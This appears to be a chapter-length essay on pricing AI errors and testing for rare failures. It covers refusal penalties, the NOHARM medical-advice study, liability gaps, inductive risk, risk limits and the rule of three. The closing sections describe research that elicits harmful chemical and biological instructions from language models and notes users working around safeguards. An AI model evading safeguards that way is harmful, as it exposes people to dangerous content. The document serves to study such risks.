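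The penalty for refusing matters too. When it is 2, the threshold for the middle question is (2 − 2) / 3 = 0, so for half of the scale the best policy is to answer however unsure the model is, provided the question has an answer. With no penalty for refusing, the threshold for that question would be 67 per cent. For a question where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 15, the threshold is 81 per cent when the penalty for refusing is 2 and 94 per cent when there is none. Lei and colleagues recalculated the ranking for refusal penalties from 0 to 64. It hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 on, with GPT-5.6 Sol gaining as the penalty rose. They say each evaluator should set this penalty, and a hospital with a staffed helpline would reasonably choose a lower one than a service that has no one to pass questions to.

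The instructions given to the models also affected their scores. In the main comparison, every model was instructed to answer only if it had enough information and felt confident. When Lei and colleagues removed that instruction for four models, all four answered more than 70 per cent of the questions, and their UtilityAUC fell by 0.07 to 0.13. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash is 0.09. Anyone who approves a model based on such a test would therefore have to approve the instructions too.

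The penalties are the least secure part because language models judged the harm, and several of those models were also among the 20 tested. To check the models' judgments, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, so the models and the students broadly agreed about which mistakes are worse.

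The threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than another, and agreement about the order does not establish that. The statistical model estimates the ratio between two penalties from how consistently the judges choose one question over the other. If every judge agreed that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, the method would give the first loss a far higher penalty, although the two are nearly equal. Two very different harms could also get similar penalties if judges often disagreed about which was worse. The judges had to imagine an ordinary adult who relies on the wrong answer, and neither the models nor the students had records of the harm such mistakes had caused.

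## Where do the cost figures come from, and who sets them?

The clinic can work out the cost of a false alarm from its payroll records, but the 1,000 that its cost matrix assigns to a miss was made up. To replace that figure, somebody has to find out what happens to patients whose urgent messages are answered late, and then express strokes, lost wages and anxiety in a single unit.

### Putting a price on an error

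The most direct way to estimate the cost of an error is to look up what similar errors have cost in the past. Insurers set premiums from claims in this way, and the figures are sums that somebody paid. But the method needs a long record of similar errors, which a new product lacks, and the record includes only losses that people noticed, traced to the error and pursued. Russell Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that of 280 hospital patients in New York injured by negligent care, only eight had filed a malpractice claim. A clinic that estimated the cost of errors from its claims history would be using a small and probably unusual fraction of them.

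Health economists first measure harm as lost health, then convert it to money. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. If a delayed reply leaves a patient with a disability that lowers each of her remaining 20 years from 1 to 0.8, she loses 4 QALYs. Economists can use this measure to compare the harm from a stroke with the harm from a badly treated infection. They need data on how delay changes patients' health, and surveys in which people say how bad each condition is. To compare the loss with a nurse's wages, they also need a price per QALY. For about two decades NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which would put the cost of this delay at £80,000 to £120,000. Critics object that the method gives less weight to saving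 people who are old or already disabled, because they have fewer healthy years to lose.

Economists can also ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk. If 100,000 patients would each pay $50 a year for a service that prevents one death a year among them, the group values preventing that death at $5 million. Such surveys can cover harms that have no market price, such as three days of worry. But the answers are often insensitive to the size of the harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Richer people can also pay more, so the surveys put a higher value on preventing their injuries.

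Asking experts how severe each error would be takes the fewest resources of any method, since it needs only cases and raters, yet few benchmark makers do it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguished levels of harm. Only 14 of these gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The makers of the other 22 relied on their own judgment, had a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason.

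### NOHARM

One of the most careful severity ratings so far concerns medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study led mainly from Stanford and Harvard, used 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist about a patient. The researchers chose these from 16,399 consultations, taking ten from each of ten specialties. To list what a doctor might do in each case, such as order a certain test or start a certain drug, they asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. After they merged the duplicates, 4,249 options remained in total.

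A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then rated the options, with three raters for each. Their nine-point scale covered both whether an action does more good than harm and how severe the harm would be if the doctor got it wrong. Taking a harmful action and leaving out a necessary one both count as errors. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5 per cent of the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate.

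In the first version of the study, posted in December 2025, 31 language models made at least one potentially severe error in 9 to 22 per cent of cases. Omissions made up 76.6 per cent of the severe errors. For example, a model might fail to suggest a test needed for a timely diagnosis. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always reassures the patient and recommends nothing else. It made a severe error in about 29 per cent of cases, more than any of the models.

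Wu and colleagues revised the study in 2026, adding ten altered versions of each case and testing newer systems. The range widened to between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions rose to over 80 per cent of severe errors. Doing nothing led to severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. No patient received the advice, and the researchers chose somewhat puzzling cases, so these figures are not rates of injury in ordinary practice.

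Existing benchmarks predicted these results moderately at best. In the first version, the models' safety scores correlated at 0.61 with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and at 0.64 with their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Even the higher correlation leaves about 59 per cent of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Scores on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, did not correlate significantly with safety.

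Omissions account for most of the severe errors, so a tester who assigns costs only to dangerous statements will miss them and favor models that recommend little. Wu and colleagues found that moderately restrained models were the safest. GPT-5, a fairly restrained model, scored higher on safety when they prompted it to do as much good as possible.

### From severity levels to ratios

The physicians' ratings rank harms by severity, but the expected-cost formula also requires ratios between them. In the revised study, a moderate error counts as much as 8 mild ones and a severe error as much as 24. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest at which a small change hardly affected the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it is no evidence that a severe harm, which can shorten a patient's life, is exactly as bad as three moderate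 ones.

Yu and colleagues chose different weights for a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. With experts' help, they weighted their three levels of severity at 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the worst level counts 10 times as much as the mildest. If a system made 10 severe errors and 100 mild ones, the total cost would equal that of 340 mild errors at a ratio of 24 to 1, and 200 at a ratio of 10 to 1. The two scales cover different harms and neither is obviously wrong, but a certifier who sets a maximum total cost would have to choose between them.

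The NOHARM raters were also told to consider only medical harm to the patient. An unnecessary scan therefore counts only for the risk it poses to that patient, not for its price or the delay for the next person who needs the scanner.

Panels of specialists are slow and expensive, so benchmark makers are tempted to have language models do the rating. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which does this for medical answers, cites a finding that different models hardly agree when they give absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In NOHARM, model judges agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other, but they were checking answers against a list that physicians had already rated. Models may therefore be able to apply a severity scale but not set one. Comparing errors side by side, as Lei and colleagues had their models do, avoids absolute scores but still leaves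 it uncertain how many times worse one error is than another.

### Why the same wrong answer can cost more or less

A severity rating also assumes a setting. If the clinic's software marks "my chest feels tight" as routine, the cost depends partly on how soon someone notices. If a nurse skims the routine messages at noon, the patient may wait only an hour or two. If nobody looks for days, a heart attack may go untreated. The cost also depends on whether the clinic can undo the damage. Staff can't restore heart muscle that died during the delay, but they can rebook an appointment that the software wrongly cancelled.

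Noticing errors costs money too. Suppose a check costs $2 per message and catches four out of five errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. If 50 messages in 1,000 are wrong, checking them all costs $2,000 and saves $40,000. If a better product gets only 2 in 1,000 wrong, checking still costs $2,000 but saves only $1,600, so a clinic watching its budget will stop checking, and both errors will get through. Wu and colleagues also worry that doctors are more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model that is usually right. A more accurate system therefore makes fewer errors, but each one can cost more because people are less likely to catch it.

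The cost of an error also depends on how many people it affects at once. A tired nurse's mistake affects one clinic on one day. If 500 clinics use the same software and an update makes it misread a common phrase, the same kind of patient waits in all of them, and neighboring clinics can't help because they have the same problem. But once somebody notices, the vendor can fix all 500 with one update. A second product may catch some of these errors, since Wu and colleagues found that models improved another model's advice more than their own.

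Two systems with the same error rate can differ in potential harm simply because more people use one of them. In Yu and colleagues' mental health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave poor responses in 12.5 per cent of tests about suicide attempts. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, based on how many teenagers use each company's product and how bad the responses were. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about use and doesn't count actual injuries. It reflects ChatGPT's popularity more than the model's quality, but a public health agency would want to know it.

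People also judge a harm differently when the person harmed chose the risk. A patient who reads a warning and then uses a symptom checker at home has accepted some risk, whereas the clinic's patients simply wrote to their clinic and may never learn that software sorted their messages. The same injury counts for the same number of QALYs in both cases, but whether patients accepted the risk affects how much of it other people may impose on them.

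### Who pays

A clinic with 20,000 patients could work out its own costs correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose its new software saves nurses' time worth $100,000 a year, and the false alarms cost $5,000. Compared with the old routine, the software delays 50 urgent messages a year, after subtracting those it speeds up. Five of those delays cause serious injuries, each costing the patient $200,000 in lost health, lost wages and extra treatment. One injured patient in 50 wins full compensation, so the clinic expects to pay 5 × 1/50 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year.

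| Per year | Clinic | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' time saved | +$100,000 | 0 | +$100,000 |
| False alarms | −$5,000 | 0 | −$5,000 |
| Serious injuries | 0 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Expected compensation | −$20,000 | +$20,000 | 0 |
| Balance | +$75,000 | −$980,000 | −$905,000 |

The figures are invented, but the structure is common. The clinic comes out $75,000 ahead, while everyone together loses $905,000. The clinic would have a financial reason to drop the software only if nearly one in ten injured patients won compensation. The vendor may lose even less if its contract limits what it owes. This can happen without bad faith, because the costs in the third row don't appear in the clinic's accounts.

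Yu and colleagues' estimate of a company's liability for copyright violations shows the same gap. They consider a platform with 3.6 million queries a year and assume that roughly 1 per cent of these are attempts to trick the model into copying protected text. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, failed 0.6 per cent of such tests, which implies 216 violations a year. About 0.2 per cent of violations lead to a lawsuit, with typical damages of $31,591, so the company should expect to pay about $13,600 a year. If each violation cost the copyright owner as much as a court would award, the owners would lose $6.8 million a year, 500 times as much.

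The real loss is probably far smaller, because courts can set such damages partly to deter, and Yu and colleagues give only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, the low rate of lawsuits cuts the company's bill by a factor of 500 without reducing the owners' losses. A buyer can reasonably use its own column when deciding what to pay for a product, but a certifier whose statement other people will rely on needs to know the total and who bears it.

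### Does accepting a claim require a judgment about costs?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether someone in the position of an engineer running the clinic's test can just report the facts and leave others to set the cost figures.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make an ethical judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis, whether or not they realize it. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

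Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such a judgment and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor inoculating children, so whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report the probability that the vaccine is safe, and let the doctor and the vet each weigh how bad an error would be in their own case.

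Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 98 per cent is to accept the hypothesis that it is 98 per cent, so the scientist must still make the same judgment, now about the probability. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not think anyone had, and it bears little resemblance to science as people know it, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

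Jeffrey's advice works fairly well for a benchmark, since each clinic can apply its own costs to published counts of misses and false alarms. A certificate can't be neutral in this way, because certifying a system means accepting the claim that it meets a requirement. But Jeffrey also allowed for a scientist who makes a separate decision for each use, which is close to what a certifier does when a certificate is limited to an intended use. Whoever signs that certificate has to weigh the cost of being wrong for that use, as Rudner said, so the two philosophers' views lead to much the same advice for a certifier even though they disagree about what science is.

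### Judgments made before the score

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgments enter earlier than the choice of whether to accept a hypothesis. Her examples came from research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists had examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as harmless risks leaving people exposed. Any probability that a statistician later calculates from the slides depends on that choice, so reporting the probability doesn't avoid the value judgment.

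Douglas later argued, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, that science that informs public policy should not try to be free of values. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* likewise concludes that, for practical reasons, scientific advisers have to make value judgments.

Labelling the clinic's test messages is much like reading those slides. If two nurses call a message urgent and a third calls it routine, somebody has to choose the label, and that choice determines whether the software has made an error. In the first version of NOHARM, an error counted as severe only if all the raters said so, and otherwise it dropped to a lower level. Under the later weights, a drop from severe (24) to moderate (8) would cut an error's weight by two-thirds. The rule prevents one alarmist rater from making an error count as severe, but it also downgrades a harm that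 two out of three doctors considered severe.

The choice of test cases raises the same issue. Any specialist who reviewed a NOHARM case could veto it, so the benchmark contains only cases whose recommended treatment every reviewer accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes disputed cases, which may be the ones doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on.

Pass marks show the judgment about cost most plainly. Requiring the software to catch 95 per cent of urgent messages means accepting that 5 urgent patients in 100 will wait. The clinic must also decide how sure it wants to be that the software reaches 95 per cent, because a product can pass or fail by chance. Statisticians often accept a 5 per cent chance of error, but Rudner pointed out that this figure is a custom with no strict theory behind it.

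A benchmark maker can leave some of these choices to users. If it published each rater's verdict, a cautious clinic could count an error as severe whenever even one doctor did. Users still couldn't reweight cases that the maker left out of the test. Rudner thought scientists come closer to objectivity when they state precisely which value judgments they have made, and a test report could do that in a page.

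### A fixed limit on risk

Once the clinic has estimated the harm, someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and one approach is to set a limit in advance. The best-known figures come from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

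HSE devised these figures for industrial hazards, but the clinic can try applying them to its software. Among 20,000 patients, the public limit allows two deaths a year, and the broadly acceptable level allows one every 50 years. The software delays 50 urgent messages a year, so it exceeds the public limit only if more than one delay in 25 is fatal, and falls below the broadly acceptable level only if fewer than one in 2,500 is fatal. Most plausible estimates lie between those two rates, where the clinic has to compare costs again.

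A fixed limit protects the individual, because no amount of benefit to others can justify exceeding it. Vendors know it beforehand and can't negotiate it case by case. HSE also has a better claim to set the figures than a vendor does, because it is a public body that has to answer for them. But a limit on deaths doesn't cover lesser injuries, and an average over 20,000 patients doesn't show that the few who write about chest pain bear most of the risk. The limit also doesn't account for what would happen without the system. In NOHARM, the do-nothing adviser had the highest rate of severe errors, even though it never recommends a dangerous drug.

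HSE has a stricter rule for disasters. It considers an accident intolerable if it could kill 50 or more people at once and is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A regulator could apply similar reasoning to software that hundreds of clinics share, because one faulty update can injure many people before anybody notices.

### Parity with people

A certifier could instead ask only that a system do as well as the people who do the job now, which may seem fairer. That comparison doesn't require putting a price on an injury, provided the system makes the same kinds of errors as those people. Wu and colleagues, who think critics of medical AI should ask "compared with what?", had ten internal medicine doctors work through 30 of the NOHARM cases without AI tools. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower.

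The result depends on who takes the test. Here, generalists answered questions that real doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists would presumably have set a higher standard. The generalists could search the internet but, unlike doctors at work, could not see the patient's full record. The comparison with doctors working without AI will also date quickly, because Wu and colleagues report that two-thirds of American physicians already use language models. In the revised study, the researchers tested 101 doctors in three conditions, one of which allowed any resource, including AI.

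Equal averages can also hide unequal harm. If nurses and software each miss 50 urgent messages a year, but the nurses' misses are scattered and the software's all come from patients who write poor English, those patients have grounds for complaint even though the totals are equal. The existing standard may itself be bad. If a clinic's nurses take two days to reach urgent messages, software that does as well or better may still leave patients in danger. Under parity, the standard is whatever a profession happens to do, although nobody chose it as a standard and the patients had no say in it.

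### Net benefit and the people who lose

A third approach is to approve a system if its benefits outweigh its harms, compared with what would realistically happen without it. Of these standards, only this one fully counts the patients a system helps. If software speeds up 500 urgent messages and delays 50, a rule based only on the 50 delays would reject it, and a net 450 more patients would wait longer. The third approach also treats omissions and harmful actions alike, which the NOHARM results suggest is important.

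But a sum of benefits and harms needs a single unit, so it has every weakness of the methods used to price errors. The result can also change sign depending on whose costs are included, as it did in the clinic's accounts. Even when the total is calculated honestly, large gains for some people can outweigh a serious injury to someone who gains nothing. Economists sometimes answer that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but an injured patient may object that the winners have not done so.

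HSE's scheme partly deals with this objection by combining the approaches. It protects each person with an upper limit on risk, and below that limit HSE decides by comparing costs. A certifier could likewise limit the risk to any group of patients and require a net benefit below that limit, though somebody would still have to choose the limit and the weights.

Technical experts know best how often a delay leads to a stroke, but that gives them no special authority on how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state whose values their harm ratings reflect. They also note that when demographic groups consistently disagree about how harmful something is, averaging their answers loses information. NICE faced a similar problem when deciding on treatments, and in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it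 on value judgments. The clinic could ask a panel of its own patients, including some who write in a second language, how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. It should ask them before the vendor's results arrive, so that nobody can choose the ratio to suit the product.

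## How rare an error can a test rule out?

Suppose the clinic's panel of patients has decided that the software may miss at most one urgent message in 1,000. The vendor tests it on 300 urgent messages, and the software catches them all. Even this perfect score doesn't show that the software meets the limit, because software that misses one urgent message in 300, more than three times the limit, would also catch all 300 in 37 per cent of such tests.

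### The rule of three

If the software misses each urgent message with probability p, it catches n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a run without misses has only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

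If a test of n cases produces no misses, we can rule out a true miss rate above 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because at any higher rate more than 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one miss. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Urgent messages tested without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses the bound still allows in a million urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
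| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To meet the panel's limit, the vendor needs 3,000 urgent messages without a miss. If one message in 20 is urgent, somebody has to label about 60,000 messages to find them. A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the vendor then needs about 4,700 urgent messages. With no misses but 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

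### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 messages are 300 messages, each written in ten versions. If the software treats all ten versions of a message alike, the test contains only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 per cent. Usually the results for the ten versions will agree only partly. A common correction divides the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each message and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 messages count as about 545 independent trials, and the bound is 0.55 per cent.

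The rule also assumes that the test messages are a random sample from the intended use. Suppose 2 per cent of the clinic's urgent messages come from patients who use a translation app, the test contains none of these, and the software misses half of them. These messages alone bring the miss rate to 1 per cent, ten times the bound from 3,000 tests without a miss. Testing another 30,000 messages from the same source as the first 3,000 would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

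Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in a different one. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. If the vendor finds a miss, retrains the software and runs the same messages again, a clean result shows mainly that the retraining worked on those messages. The count has to start again from zero, with new messages, after the retraining and after every later update.

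### Rare errors that cost a great deal

The clinic also has to multiply each error rate by a cost, and a rare error can matter as much as a common one. Suppose a system makes both of these errors:

| | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 100 uses | 1 in 100,000 uses |
| Cost of each error | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost per use | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number in 3,000 tests | 30 | 0.03 |
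| Chance that 3,000 tests contain none | almost 0 | 97% |

The true expected cost is 20 per use, but hardly any test of this size will give a figure near that. In 97 per cent of tests, the tester will see only the common error and report a cost of about 10. In nearly all the others, one rare error will turn up and raise the reported cost by 333 per use, to about 343.

A tester who sees no rare error can still calculate how much it might cost. The upper bound on its rate is 0.1 per cent, so if each error costs a million, the average cost could be as high as 1,000 per use. Lowering that bound to 10 per use would take 300,000 tests without such an error. Published safety scores seldom include such a calculation. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed, typically with no confidence interval.

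### A billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A common requirement for each critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is less strict than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

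In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. A system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing a single copy would wait, on average, more than a million years. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

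Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

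Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in use. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tester cannot speed it up much. But if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, testing it to the same standard takes only about 1.3 years. The clinic's software is more like this second system, since a computer could sort a year's messages in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. At one minute per message, a nurse would need 1,000 hours to label 60,000 messages.

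Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before they could give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

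Other writers concluded from this work that nobody could demonstrate a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set any such limit and call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. The failure probability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and the weak point was now the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. If the marking program misses one error in ten, 30,000 tests with no recorded errors provide about as much evidence as 27,000 perfectly marked ones. No number of tests will reveal a type of error that the program always misses.

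In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues against giving up on measurement. He says that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

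### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a simpler case, because human drivers set an obvious standard. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

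Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people takes much longer, because some deaths will occur and statisticians must tell two similar rates apart. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, they would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, before the upper bound could be expected to fall below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimated that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish, before the cars go on sale, how often they will kill or injure people.

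The safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016) points out that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone when a computer drives. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

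This requires much less driving but uses crashes as a proxy for deaths. The proxy works as long as driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids nearly all parking bumps but occasionally fails to brake at full speed could have a better crash record than human drivers and still kill more people.

### What the tester already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The contributor considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers had before the car went on the road.

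The clinic could reason in the same way. Suppose its advisers have studied how the vendor built the software and how similar products performed. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that it misses one urgent message in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it misses one in 1,000. A test of 3,000 urgent messages would find no misses 97 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent of the time in the second. If the test finds no misses, the probability of the higher miss rate falls, by Bayes' rule, from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The clinic would then be more than 99 per cent sure that the software misses only one urgent message in 100,000. Without the advisers' estimates, it would need to test about 300,000 urgent messages with no misses to establish that rate.

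Most of that confidence came from the advisers. The test was good at ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000, but software that misses one in 10,000 would also pass it 74 per cent of the time. If the advisers were wrong to exclude that rate, the test would probably not reveal the mistake. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in their own example, where an observer could test for 1,000 hours and wanted an even chance of a million hours without failure. The observer essentially had to believe in that chance before the test began.

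A developer's good record gives only limited support for its next product. If ten earlier products made by the same method all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the estimated chance that the next one will too is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

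### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

A tester can also collect examples of rare situations deliberately. Suppose one message in 200 mentions chest pain. If the software sorts 3,000 such messages without a serious error, its serious error rate on them is below 0.1 per cent. Serious errors on chest pain messages then occur in fewer than five of every million messages overall. A tester who sampled messages at random would need 600,000 to reach the same bound.

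Yu and colleagues use this kind of calculation to convert benchmark scores into rates of failure in use. In one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 were of this kind. Multiplying the two rates gives about 11 failures per million requests. A few hundred targeted prompts are enough to measure the 2.2 per cent, but a tester using ordinary requests would need about 90,000, on average, to see one failure.

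Both numbers have to be right. If people in distress write differently from the prompts in the benchmark, the 2.2 per cent is wrong for them, and the proportion of such requests will vary between products. The approach also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. The clinic might collect thousands of messages about chest pain and none about a drug interaction that its nurses have never seen. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 170 use prepared prompts to test for known problems, and only two are designed to find problems that nobody has anticipated.

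### Forecasts from near misses

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run, so a tester can estimate how often a prompt leads to a failure as well as whether it did so once. A prompt that the model refuses 99,999 times in 100,000 is more dangerous than one it always refuses, but a single run will almost never show the difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

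Their forecast relies on a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least one in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 1.7 per cent of the time, although the tester may never have seen it.

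Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Of the forecasts, 72 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true value and 34 per cent were too low. Some missed by much more than a factor of ten, so the average error was a factor of about 50. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of useful instructions.

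The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Users who learn from failed attempts to get around a model's safeguards break that assumption. The fit also uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a different sample of prompts can change the forecast considerably.

To measure a very small elicitation probability, a tester may have to run the same prompt a million times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of runs by altering a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often. They then corrected for how much more likely the alteration made each answer. They used the results from 30 per cent of their prompts to forecast risks for the remaining 70 per cent. Their 7,725 prompts were 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, which is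 much less variety than a product would receive from the public.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases come fairly close to a failure, a tenth of those come closer, and so on, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method searches the model's internal states, which it can vary gradually, instead of trying one text after another.

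Auditors may miss a danger if an estimate is too low, and they waste time if it is too high. When Parulekar and Liu weighted both errors about equally, their method did best or tied for best. When they penalized low estimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might therefore sensibly choose the older method, even though it is less accurate.

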